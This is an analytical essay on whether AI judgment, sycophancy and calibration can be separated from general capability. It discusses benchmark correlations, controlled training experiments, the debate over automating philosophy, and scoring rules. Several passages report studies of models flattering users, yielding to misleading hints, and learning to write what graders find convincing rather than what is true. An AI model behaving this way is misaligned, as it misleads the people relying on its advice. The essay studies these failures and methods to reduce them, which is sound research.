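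The 2024 result on sycophancy had a precedent. Perez and colleagues, whose questions Ren and colleagues reused in "Safetywashing", had already found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. But in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied "Safetywashing", Ren and colleagues predicted that more capable models would become less sycophantic. They noted that TruthfulQA had seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and expected sycophancy to change in the same way.

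There is little sign so far that sycophancy is still rising with capability. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots the sycophancy of many models against their release dates. Every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 is small and could easily be chance (p = 0.136). Release date is an imperfect stand-in for capability, but if capability still drove sycophancy upwards as strongly as the 2024 correlation suggests, two years of rapid progress should probably have produced a clearer increase.

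The difficulty of the test also matters, because a weak model can appear to have better judgment than a strong one when the questions are too hard for it to rationalise a wrong answer. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave in to misleading hints on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 never did. The paper's explanation is that building a plausible argument for a wrong answer takes some ability. On an easier set of questions, GPT-3.5 gave in 24% to 32% of the time.

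### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation with capability may only reflect how people have built models so far. One reader of the post on the 2024 results pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety. The reader added that if future developers remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for weapons knowledge will change sign. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the paper's authors accepted these limits but defended correlations as a practical starting point for identifying which problems will persist as models grow.

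A successful project to improve judgment can create a high correlation between judgment and capability. Suppose every developer adopts a training method that improves judgment and works best on strong models. Judgment will then rise steeply with capability, and someone who computes the correlation afterwards may conclude that nobody can improve judgment separately, even though the training method did. Ren and colleagues would welcome this correlation. Their ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that future progress improves those properties too.

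A high correlation also leaves more room for differences than it seems to. The share of variance that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 they share 81% and the other 19% is unshared. A model's judgment would then typically differ from what its capability predicts by about 0.44 of a standard deviation, the square root of 0.19. ETHICS has an 82.2% correlation with capability, so about 32% of the variance is unshared.

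Some of that remainder is measurement error, and a researcher can find out how much by comparing two tests of the same quality. The researcher subtracts what each model's capability predicts from its result on each test, then checks whether the remainders correlate. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for two tests of whether a model goes along with harmful requests. After they adjusted for knowledge, the two still correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but at least part of what knowledge didn't explain seems to have been a real difference between models. Nobody appears to have done the same with two tests of judgment.

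Noise in a benchmark can also make a correlation misleadingly low. If only a quarter of the variation in a benchmark's scores reflects real differences between models, and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 with capability shows up as 0.4. A quality that is much the same as capability would then look almost distinct from it.

A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. In R-Judge, models have to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the headline measure. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

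Correlations are also unreliable when few models are tested. Even if two measures have no true connection, a sample of 26 unrelated models will show a correlation above 0.39 or below −0.39 about one time in twenty. Some of the 2024 models were related, since eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen1.5. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +0.02. The correlation between one of those measures and MMLU fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

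### Changing one model

These problems all come from comparing models that differ in many ways at once. A better test changes a single model.

The researcher makes two copies of a model and measures the judgment and general capability of both. One copy then gets the training that is supposed to improve judgment. The other gets the same amount of ordinary training, because any further training may shift the scores. The researcher then retests both copies and subtracts the second copy's changes from the first's. The differences are the training's effects on judgment and on capability. With an estimate of the default path, the researcher can use them to work out how much the training improved judgment separately from capability. Repeating the experiment on larger models shows whether the effect persists as capability grows.

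If the experiment raises judgment but not capability, the two can be separated, at least for that model and that part of judgment, however strongly they correlate across existing models. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they can't be separated, because another method might work.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar check on benchmarks. Researchers change a model's personality and see whether its safety score changes while its MMLU score stays the same. If so, the safety benchmark probably measures something other than competence.

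*FIGS* (2026) tests eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, and its results suggest that sycophancy can be changed independently of capability. With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation), the models' sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A prompt that told them to put accuracy first clearly lowered the rate for all eight. The models' parameters stayed the same, so greater capability from further training cannot explain the improvement. An instruction can also change how well a model does on other tasks, so a researcher would need to run capability benchmarks under both prompts to measure the spillover properly.

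However, the accuracy prompt made the models more likely to be cold towards users who needed some warmth. Such failures were rare under the ordinary prompt, and about half of the new ones were severe. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model may also become worse at changing its mind when it should. A model that never gives way to users would score perfectly on a simple sycophancy test but be a bad adviser. The experiment therefore needs several tests of judgment, including some that would catch an overcorrection. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), even sycophancy consists of causally separable behaviours, so a single score may not be enough to measure it either.

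It is also hard to show that capability stayed the same. A score of 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If two copies of a model took separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores could be off by about 3.5 points in either direction. Giving both copies the same questions narrows the margin, but a small spillover into capability can still go undetected, and small spillovers from many projects add up.

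Ren and colleagues raise a more practical objection, which is that researchers have often agreed to hold the model constant or to use measures that control for capability, but later work has tended to stop following such norms. For instance, research on how well vision models cope with corrupted images began with measures that controlled for capability but later used ones that didn't. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as one of their calibration measures does. No such benchmark exists yet for many parts of wisdom, but a funder can make before-and-after capability scores a condition of the grant instead of relying on a norm.

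Even a perfectly run experiment shows only how a method affected one model. If the project publishes the method, other developers may use it for something else. For example, a way of training models on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly might improve political advice in the experiment, and another company might then use it to improve AI research. To anticipate that, a funder has to ask what else the method could be used for.

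## Whether good judgment keeps pace by default

To credit a project with improving judgment, a funder has to estimate how much judgment would have improved anyway. Nobody can measure this for models that don't exist yet, so people argue about it from general considerations. In a 2026 interview, Forethought and Wei Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The answer depends mainly on how similar the methods of good judgment are to the methods of science, how well developers can train models on questions whose answers nobody can check, and how much customers will pay for better judgment.

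Most of the debate is about philosophical judgment, because its answers are the hardest to check and a lag is therefore most likely there.

### Shared methods

Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long worried about how well AI can do philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his 2023 remark that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. The methods of the two also look different, at least on the surface, so Dai finds it suspicious to assume that the same AI techniques will happen to work equally well for both.

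His main evidence is that people have managed to write down, at least roughly, what ideal science would look like. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It considers every computer program that would have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and lets them vote on what comes next. If $x$ is the data, written as zeros and ones, the total weight of the programs that fit it is

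$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x \text{ first}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The probability that the next digit is 1 is roughly the share of this weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. A ten-bit program counts eight times as much as a thirteen-bit one, so the rule prefers simple explanations, and a program drops out as soon as it conflicts with the data. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, but the formula says what a perfect predictor would do. Logic and set theory play a similar role for mathematics. Dai grants that these formalisations are far from perfect, but he knows of nothing comparable for philosophy.

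The missing piece would be a solution to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai judges from comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, that this may take at least several decades. Relatedly, Ruthenis thinks the main obstacle to automating philosophy and wisdom is that nobody has defined them precisely enough to tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

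Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, takes the opposing view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also denies that philosophers mainly study words or concepts. A philosopher of knowledge studies knowledge itself, as an ornithologist studies birds and not the word "bird". He thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through a few visionaries.

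If Williamson is right, the outlook for automation is good. AI systems that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy, because the two overlap so much. Small contributions also suit AI, because developers can run many copies of a system on different parts of a problem at once. The LessWrong post draws both conclusions, but its author, who earlier leaned towards Williamson, now tentatively thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

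One critic of an earlier version replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in the list of Williamson's claims and found that nearly all still sounded plausible. This is a little unfair, because the list left out Williamson's arguments. He usually takes an alleged difference between philosophy and science and tries to show that it is minor or rests on a misdescription of one of them. But the critic's main point holds, because whether AI can learn philosophy depends on how people find out that a philosophical claim is wrong, and calling philosophy a science doesn't settle that.

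Williamson's advice to philosophers also suggests that the overlap is incomplete. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better*, he wants them to prefer precision to profundity, build formal models that make testable predictions, and accept constraints from other disciplines. He would have little need to recommend this if most philosophers already did it. The parts of philosophy that already work this way are probably the ones AI will learn first.

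Another objection is that philosophy is what we call the questions left over once the tractable ones have become their own fields, as happened with physics and logic. On this definition, philosophy lacks good methods because a question with a good method soon stops counting as philosophy. A lag in philosophy would then be almost inevitable, but also less alarming, since AI systems might keep turning philosophical questions into scientific ones. The worrying questions would be those that need answers before they become scientific, such as how to treat AI systems that may be conscious.

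Language models learned to write grammatical sentences from examples, without anyone giving them a complete grammar. So Dai's argument seems too strong if it means that AI can't learn a skill until people can describe it explicitly. But language models had an enormous number of correct sentences to learn from, whereas philosophers disagree about which of their field's many arguments are correct. The lack of an explicit method therefore matters most where there are also no examples that people agree are correct.

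Training that makes an AI system highly intelligent might also make it good at philosophy without teaching it the method, and humans are a precedent. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, points out that evolution selected people for reproducing and not for having true philosophical beliefs. Yet people developed a general ability to reason, and he thinks it has given them some philosophical knowledge, such as that logical positivism is false. Logical positivism is the doctrine, once held by serious philosophers, that statements nobody can verify are meaningless.

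He could see this going either way, because careful reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more consistent, in which case a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. Human history supports the idea that philosophical ability eventually follows from general ability, but not that it keeps pace, since people could make weapons and build empires long before they had good answers to most moral questions.

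A system might also lack something that human reasoners have. Perhaps only a being that has felt pain can see why pain is bad, or only a conscious one can understand consciousness. Adelstein replies that models trained on human writing pick up many human intuitions, and that current ones agree that intense, pointless pain is bad. Adelstein adds that if consciousness turned out to be necessary, people could try to build conscious AI systems for moral reflection. But someone would need to be able to tell whether they had succeeded, which is a hard philosophical question.

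Rudolf Laine's view that language models are products of amortised optimisation, the stored learning behind much of wisdom, gives a more specific reason for optimism. He compares stored learning with fresh computation in GPT-4, whose training reportedly took about $10^{25}$ calculations. Producing one token, a word or piece of a word, takes about $5 \times 10^{14}$, so the same computation could produce about 20 billion tokens. A model that used so much computation to absorb experience, and uses so little for any one answer, might be wise relative to its intelligence. Programmers already use such models as they would an experienced colleague who knows the established practice for every situation.

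In 2024 Laine thought that language models understood the world less well than a person does, gave bland advice, and judged evidence quite poorly. Somebody with good judgment therefore had to supervise the use of their stored experience. He also expected models to automate more of mathematics and routine writing than of business decisions and philosophy, because it is easier to judge the quality of a proof or a routine document.

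Developers have since begun training models to reason at length before they answer. Much of the recent progress in general capability probably comes from this, as James Tillman says in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay published by Forethought. In Laine's terms, long reasoning is closer to working a problem out on the spot, so recent progress may have favoured intelligence over wisdom. But long reasoning also relies on stored learning, which a model needs to rule out bad plans as it searches. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans, and the model has to decide which few deserve attention.

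On methods alone, then, AI seems likely to learn some philosophy along with everything else, but it remains doubtful whether it will learn to tell good philosophy from philosophy that only looks good.

### Feedback

Developers have trained many reasoning models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This works well for mathematics problems with known solutions and code that has to pass tests. But no program can grade an essay on whether a government should nationalise its AI companies. People or other models can grade it, but the model then learns to write what its graders find convincing, whether or not it is true.

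An early model of this type, OpenAI's o1, showed the expected pattern in 2024. It improved on its predecessor much more in subjects with clear answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-response writing, and it did slightly worse in personal writing. Developers have since had two years, a long time in AI, to find better ways of training on hard-to-check tasks.

Tillman gives a reason to think the pattern could get stronger. Early reasoning models improved when they could think for longer, but apparently only up to the longest reasoning they had done in training. If a model had trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, giving it a million would not help further. Some newer models keep improving with far more reasoning than they used in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He defines its ceiling as the multiple of the training amount at which performance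 stops rising. He expects the ceiling to be higher in mathematics or computer security, where a system can recognise small steps forward, than in fields where progress is hard to recognise.

Suppose a model's ceiling is 1,000 in mathematics and 2 in political advice. With a small budget for thinking, it might be about equally good at both. A company that then spent 1,000 times as much on each question would get much better mathematics and hardly any better advice. The gap would therefore depend on how much people spend running a model as well as how they trained it. However, Tillman expects the gains to spread to new fields as AI systems learn to notice finer differences in quality. He bases his argument on how training works and offers no measurements of judgment.

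Philosophy's independence from experiments could also help much of it advance faster than the empirical fields once there are very large numbers of capable AI systems. Adelstein expects the need to interact with the physical world to become a crucial bottleneck at that point. Medical researchers, for example, have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, while philosophers mostly need to think.

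Others think that faster reasoning also goes wrong faster when it has no contact with reality. In the discussion of Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, one reader argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless something regularly corrects them, and that even physicists who study the foundations of reality need particle accelerators and space telescopes. The reader expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked for examples of people who had cleared up philosophical questions this way, and the reader answered mainly from personal experience. Building a company teaches people about incentives and their own limits, but it seems unlikely to settle what anyone owes to a digital mind.

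The two sides may partly be talking about different questions. In an online discussion of how AI might help with its own risks, Cotton-Barratt distinguished two levels of philosophical competence. Weak philosophical competence is good reasoning about complex empirical questions whose answers nobody can test yet, but where a clear framework helps people make better predictions. Strong philosophical competence is good reasoning about all philosophical questions, including those that may have no empirical answer, such as whether there are moral facts.

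Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to have at least weak competence in judgment by the time they approach strong superintelligence. Good judgment would be useful for many tasks, and systems slightly above human level would probably notice that. Developers could also select for it, for example by building a simulated world with hidden laws, letting models observe part of it, and asking them about a part they can't observe. The models would have to choose a good framework instead of looking up the answer, but the developers would know the answer and could see which training methods worked best.

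He also thinks weak competence is enough for the important job of working out how to build stronger AI systems that do what people want. It is ultimately an empirical question whether a new system would do something that its users would consider terrible if they were well informed. He doesn't claim that weak competence is enough for building systems that would be safe to put in charge of the world, which would need more. He is pretty worried that strong competence won't arrive by default.

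Another participant in the same discussion was more doubtful, and put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at 30% or 40%. The estimate assumes that people have already built systems that try to do what their users want, and "competent" means that the system wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. The participant based it partly on Dai's writings and partly on o1's uneven results. The estimate is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's view, because avoiding every such catastrophe may take strong competence, and he had made no prediction about that.

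The participant also pointed out that high-energy physics fits the definition of weak competence, since many of its theories can't be tested with present technology. A system could be superhuman at such physics and still have terrible judgment about people. Cotton-Barratt agreed that developers could train a system to excel in one such field without any wider benefit. He would be more impressed by a system that did well in several of these fields without special training in any of them. This suggests that researchers could test default progress by leaving whole fields out of training and seeing whether competence appears there anyway.

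Cotton-Barratt's argument is good, but it only concerns systems close to strong superintelligence. One of his reasons assumes that mildly superintelligent systems already exist and notice that better philosophical reasoning would be useful. Before then, people might have several years of systems that could do great damage but reasoned badly about new kinds of questions. So weak competence could well arrive by default, but later than it is needed.

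Adelstein discusses two more deliberate ways to get past the lack of feedback. He calls the first the "escalating ladder". Human philosophers test AI systems, and developers modify the systems to score better, until some systems are a little better at philosophy than the philosophers who tested them. These systems then assess the next generation, which assesses the one after that. Assessors at each stage grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion. The ladder relies on people's ability to recognise good work that they could not have produced. For example, many readers can tell that Derek Parfit, one of the leading moral philosophers of the last century, was doing excellent philosophy, though very few could do it themselves.

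The ladder works only if judging stays easier than doing on every rung, and that isn't true of every task. Deciding whether a chess move is the best available is about as hard as finding the best move, because both require looking through the possible replies. If philosophy is like that, with a counterargument to every argument, a judge can't reliably assess a much better philosopher. In a 2026 podcast with Adelstein for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. They also discussed the risk that people will select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them, and so settle for something mediocre.

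Small chances of error can also add up. Suppose each generation of judges has a 5% chance of rewarding a persuasive but mistaken way of reasoning, which all later generations inherit. The chance that ten generations pass without such a mistake is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Adelstein suggests running several ladders at once and trusting the answers on which they agree. This helps if the ladders' mistakes are independent, but less if all the models learned from much the same human writing. He also says the ladders might never agree, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian may reason equally well and reach different conclusions.

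In the other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general policies for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might trust general principles or prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers the questions whose answers can't be checked. Adelstein considers this arguably the most promising plan.

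His main worry is that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not work best for the others. Finding the simplest theory that fits the data may be enough in physics, but in ethics a reasoner may also need the right intuitions to start from. If two constitutions differed only in how they treat moral intuitions, they would make the same predictions in physics and get the same score, so the contest could not show which was better, however many questions it included. It could still eliminate general faults such as overconfidence or wishful thinking. Adelstein adds that superintelligent systems should be free of some common human biases, such as the failure to care ten times as much about a problem that is ten times as large.

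Both proposals show how someone might improve philosophical judgment, but not that it will improve by itself. Philosophers would have to agree to design the tests, and a developer would have to use computing power to train systems with rival constitutions. Shulman's plan also can't begin until superintelligent systems exist, so it can't help people make decisions about building them.

### Demand

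A company will put up with difficult training if the reward is large enough. Some people expect high demand for good judgment, because almost everyone has decisions to make. One commenter on LessWrong thought wise AI advisers would be easier to create than plans for them assumed. The commenter expected companies to train for wisdom by default, because such advisers would be useful for everything from business to AI safety. They also thought simple prompts, and software that runs a model through several steps, could provide much of the remaining improvement, so people would get wiser advisers with little or no extra effort.

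The commenter's example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and reports what it finds, which gave the commenter a broader view of any given decision. A week or two later, Perplexity, a smaller company, released a tool that was nearly as good, which suggested that the right prompts had contributed a lot. This is evidence that companies can sell a tool that gathers relevant information, and that competitors will copy it quickly. But gathering information is only part of judgment. The commenter also warned about "fake wisdom", in which a flattering AI system and a careless user reinforce each other's mistakes.

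Whether customers would notice fake wisdom depends on what they can check. Someone who buys a coding tool finds out within minutes whether the code runs, but may never find out whether advice on a ten-year strategy was good. When customers can't judge quality, a company earns little by improving it and may earn more by making its advice pleasant to hear. Demand should therefore help most with the parts of judgment that are tested soon, such as forecasts that traders or insurers can compare with events, and least with philosophy.

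Customers also pay to avoid mistakes that hurt themselves, which aren't always the ones that hurt everyone else. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is deciding whether to release a new AI system. It expects to gain $2 billion, but there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks profitable. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion. An adviser that serves the company's interests perfectly would still recommend the release. Better judgment alone would not change this calculation, though liability insurance or regulation could.

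Direct economic incentives are probably stronger for automating science and technology than for automating philosophy. Demand for philosophy could still arise indirectly if a lack of philosophical progress held up something valuable. For example, if courts began to ask whether an AI system could suffer, its developer would have a use for good philosophy of mind. But that developer would strongly prefer one answer, and might pay for arguments that support it.

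In 2023, Dai took the lack of interest in the subject as a warning. He had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find and heard no mention of AI's philosophical competence. He described the views of four unnamed people he knew. One expected the first developers of AGI to gain a large lead, create digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophical questions to them. Another had an unpublished idea that they were pretty sure would make AI philosophically competent, but was too busy to discuss it. A third kept the problem in mind while working on other things, and the fourth considered it important but was better suited to other safety work. The field has grown since then, as the essay competition and Forethought's work show, but most of that interest comes from researchers and funders, so it is little evidence of what paying customers want.

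Demand will probably produce advisers that are well informed and give practical help with ordinary decisions. It seems less likely to produce advisers that tell customers unwelcome truths about rare disasters, or that reason well about questions where nobody can tell good answers from bad.

### How a small difference becomes a large one

Wisdom could improve quickly and still fall further and further behind. Suppose that capability doubles every 4 months and wisdom every 6, and that both start at 1 on some suitable scale. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale on which wisdom doubles, but they show what a modest difference in growth rates can do. After $t$ months, the ratio of capability to wisdom is

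$$\frac{2^{t/4}}{2^{t/6}} = 2^{t/12}$$

so it doubles every year:

| Months | Capability | Wisdom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 36 | 512 | 64 | 8 |

Wisdom lags further and further behind capability, even though it quadruples every year. It reaches 8 six months after capability does, and 64 a full year after. Someone who looked only at wisdom's growth might conclude that all was well. So even someone who mostly agrees with Williamson has some reason to worry. If AI speeds up both science and philosophy, philosophy could end up far behind even if it is only a little harder to automate.

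Whether a growing ratio of capability to wisdom is dangerous depends on how much wisdom each level of capability requires. In the example, capability doubles three times a year and wisdom twice, so by default each doubling of capability brings two thirds of a doubling of wisdom. If each doubling of capability requires a full doubling of wisdom, the shortfall grows by one doubling a year. If it requires only half a doubling, wisdom grows faster than the requirement by half a doubling a year, even though the ratio keeps rising.

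The example also shows why it matters whether a project boosts wisdom once or makes it grow faster. A project that doubled wisdom once, at the end of the first year, would bring the ratio back to 1, but a year later it would be 2 again. A project that shortened wisdom's doubling time from 6 months to 5 from the start would leave the ratio at about 2.3 after two years instead of 4, and the benefit would keep growing.

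People could also slow capability down until wisdom catches up. Dai has suggested that later pauses would be much easier if a first pause in AI development lasted until people knew how to build aligned systems that are philosophically and strategically competent. If capability stopped at 64 after two years while wisdom kept doubling every 6 months, wisdom would catch up in another year. That assumes wisdom can grow while capability stands still. If the two were inseparable, capability would still be four times wisdom when the pause ended.

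## Calibration and forecasting, where separation depends on the score used

A model's calibration can improve without any change in its capability, as a few lines of arithmetic can show. This makes calibration the clearest case of separability so far. But researchers use several scores for calibration and forecasting skill, and how closely either one follows capability depends on the score. On some forecasting questions, the same forecasts from more capable models are better by one score and worse by another than those of less capable models.

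### Two parts of the Brier score

Suppose a model answers many questions and attaches a confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, to each answer. Let $a(c)$ be the share of its answers at confidence $c$ that are right. The root-mean-square calibration error is the typical gap between the two:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{E\left[(a(c) - c)^2\right]}$$

Here $E$ is the average over all answers. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer but gets only 60% of them right has a calibration error of 0.3.

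The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Among answers with the same confidence, this squared distance has two sources. One is the gap between the confidence and the group's success rate. The other is the scatter of the results around that rate, since each answer is either right or wrong. The score therefore splits into two terms:

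$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\left[(a(c) - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\left[a(c)(1 - a(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the calibration error. The refinement term is small when the success rate at each level of confidence is close to 0 or 1. Lower values are better for both terms.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
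|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 60% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident, after correction | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Underconfident | 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Correcting the overconfident model's confidence removes the calibration term from its score without changing any of its answers. It still scores worse than the badly calibrated underconfident model, because that model gets more answers right.

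Refinement can improve without any change in accuracy, though. Suppose the overconfident model learns no new facts but learns to tell its strong answers from its weak ones. On half the questions it assigns 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and on the other half it assigns 30% and is right 30% of the time. Its accuracy is still 60%, but its refinement term falls to the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. Its calibration term is zero, so its Brier score is also 0.15, which is better than the underconfident model's score.

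Knowing which of one's answers to trust is a large part of good judgment, and calibration error doesn't measure it. A model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero. So does a model that accurately gives some answers higher confidence than others. Neither score is quite what a funder wants, because the Brier score mixes judgment with knowledge and calibration error leaves out this part of judgment.

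### Accuracy and calibration across models

Ren and colleagues found this difference between the scores in real models in 2024. Across chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score on the same questions, but only 20.1% with calibration error. (A positive correlation means that more accurate models did better.) The correlations were 98.6% and 2.5% for base models, and 98.5% and 15.2% for image classifiers.

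Ren and colleagues measured these correlations against accuracy on one test, whereas for most other benchmarks they used a combined capability score. Part of the 95.5% correlation arises by construction, because the Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right. They conclude that the Brier score is reasonable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but highly misleading for comparing calibration across models. A developer who announced a better Brier score as progress in calibration might therefore be safetywashing.

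The low correlation for calibration error could partly reflect noise. But chat models' calibration error was 11.5% higher on average than base models', which suggests that training can change calibration for better or worse. The difference probably arises because base models learn to predict text under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. If the next word is "yes" 60% of the time, the model scores best by giving "yes" a probability of 60%. Chat models get further training that rewards answers people like, and people may like confident answers.

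### Improving calibration on purpose

The cheapest method leaves the model alone and corrects its stated confidence afterwards. A researcher looks at the model's past answers, works out how often it was right at each level of confidence, and fits a curve that turns stated confidence into corrected confidence. A common choice is a logistic curve:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln\frac{c}{1-c})}}$$

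For example, setting $\alpha$ to 0 and $\beta$ to 0.185 changes a stated 90% to 60%, which is the correction the overconfident model needed. People who build forecasting systems often apply a correction like this as a last step.

The answers don't change, so neither does the model's score on any test that marks only answers. In the formula for a project's separate contribution, $dC$ is therefore zero and the whole gain in calibration counts regardless of the default path. Few projects in this area will ever have such a clear result.

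This gain is small, however. The curve can't help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives every answer that started at 90% the same corrected confidence. Fitting the curve also requires a record of checked past answers, which doesn't exist for many strategic and philosophical questions. A correction fitted to trivia questions may be wrong for questions about a war.

A developer can also reward calibration during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Suppose the developer subtracts the Brier penalty from that reward:

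$$\text{reward} = y - (c - y)^2$$

If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right and its stated confidence is $c$, its expected reward is $p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$. This is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.27 if it is 90%. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The developer has to keep the reward for being right, because with the penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving answers certain to be wrong and assigning them 0% confidence.

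So a developer can reward honest confidence without discouraging right answers. The algebra doesn't show how much accuracy a real model would keep, or whether honesty about math problems would carry over to politics. The before-and-after experiment with two copies of a model could answer both questions.

The experiment would also need to check whether calibration training raises capability. A coding agent that can identify the doubtful half of its work can redo that half, so a model that learns to sort its answers by how likely they are to be right may become more capable as well as better calibrated. The correction curve avoids this side effect because the model learns nothing from it. In general, the parts of calibration that are easiest to separate from capability probably also add least to judgment.

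### Forecasting quantities

The Brier score suits questions with two possible outcomes, but many important forecasts are about quantities, such as the number of people who will fall ill. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked models to estimate, for each question, the values that the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The last value, the 90th percentile, is the model's estimate of a high but still believable outcome.

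They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If $F(z)$ is the probability that the model gives to an outcome of $z$ or less, and $y$ is the actual outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be $z$ or less?" CRPS adds up these scores over every possible $z$, so it penalizes a forecast for how far it is from the outcome, not just for putting the outcome on the wrong side of a single threshold.

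For example, suppose that an epidemic is causing 1,000 cases a week and two models forecast the figure for twenty weeks' time. Both give a 60% chance that it will be above 1,000. The cautious model's 90th percentile is 5,000 and the bold model's is 500,000. The actual figure turns out to be 500. On the question of whether cases will exceed 1,000, both models have the same Brier score, 0.36. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of the gap, which comes to 450 for the cautious model and 49,950 for the bold one. (If the 90th percentile is too low, the penalty is nine tenths of the gap, so a forecaster does best on average by stating it honestly.)

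Merrill and his co-authors took their main set of questions from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They had AI players compete against each other, stopped each game at a chosen turn, and described its state in a report of about 350 lines. Language models then forecast outcomes such as a civilisation's treasury, population or territory at seven later points. No model could have learned the outcomes in training, because the games were new.

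The researchers measured the capability of 28 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the shortest horizon, the more capable models tended to make better forecasts, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and CRPS performance. At the longest horizon, they tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42. But on yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.45.

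The two kinds of question differ, so Merrill and colleagues also turned the numerical forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. For each question, they used the model's five numbers to calculate the probability it implied that the outcome would be above the median of the actual outcomes. On the four kinds of question where declines were common, the correlation with capability was +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS for the same models and forecasts.

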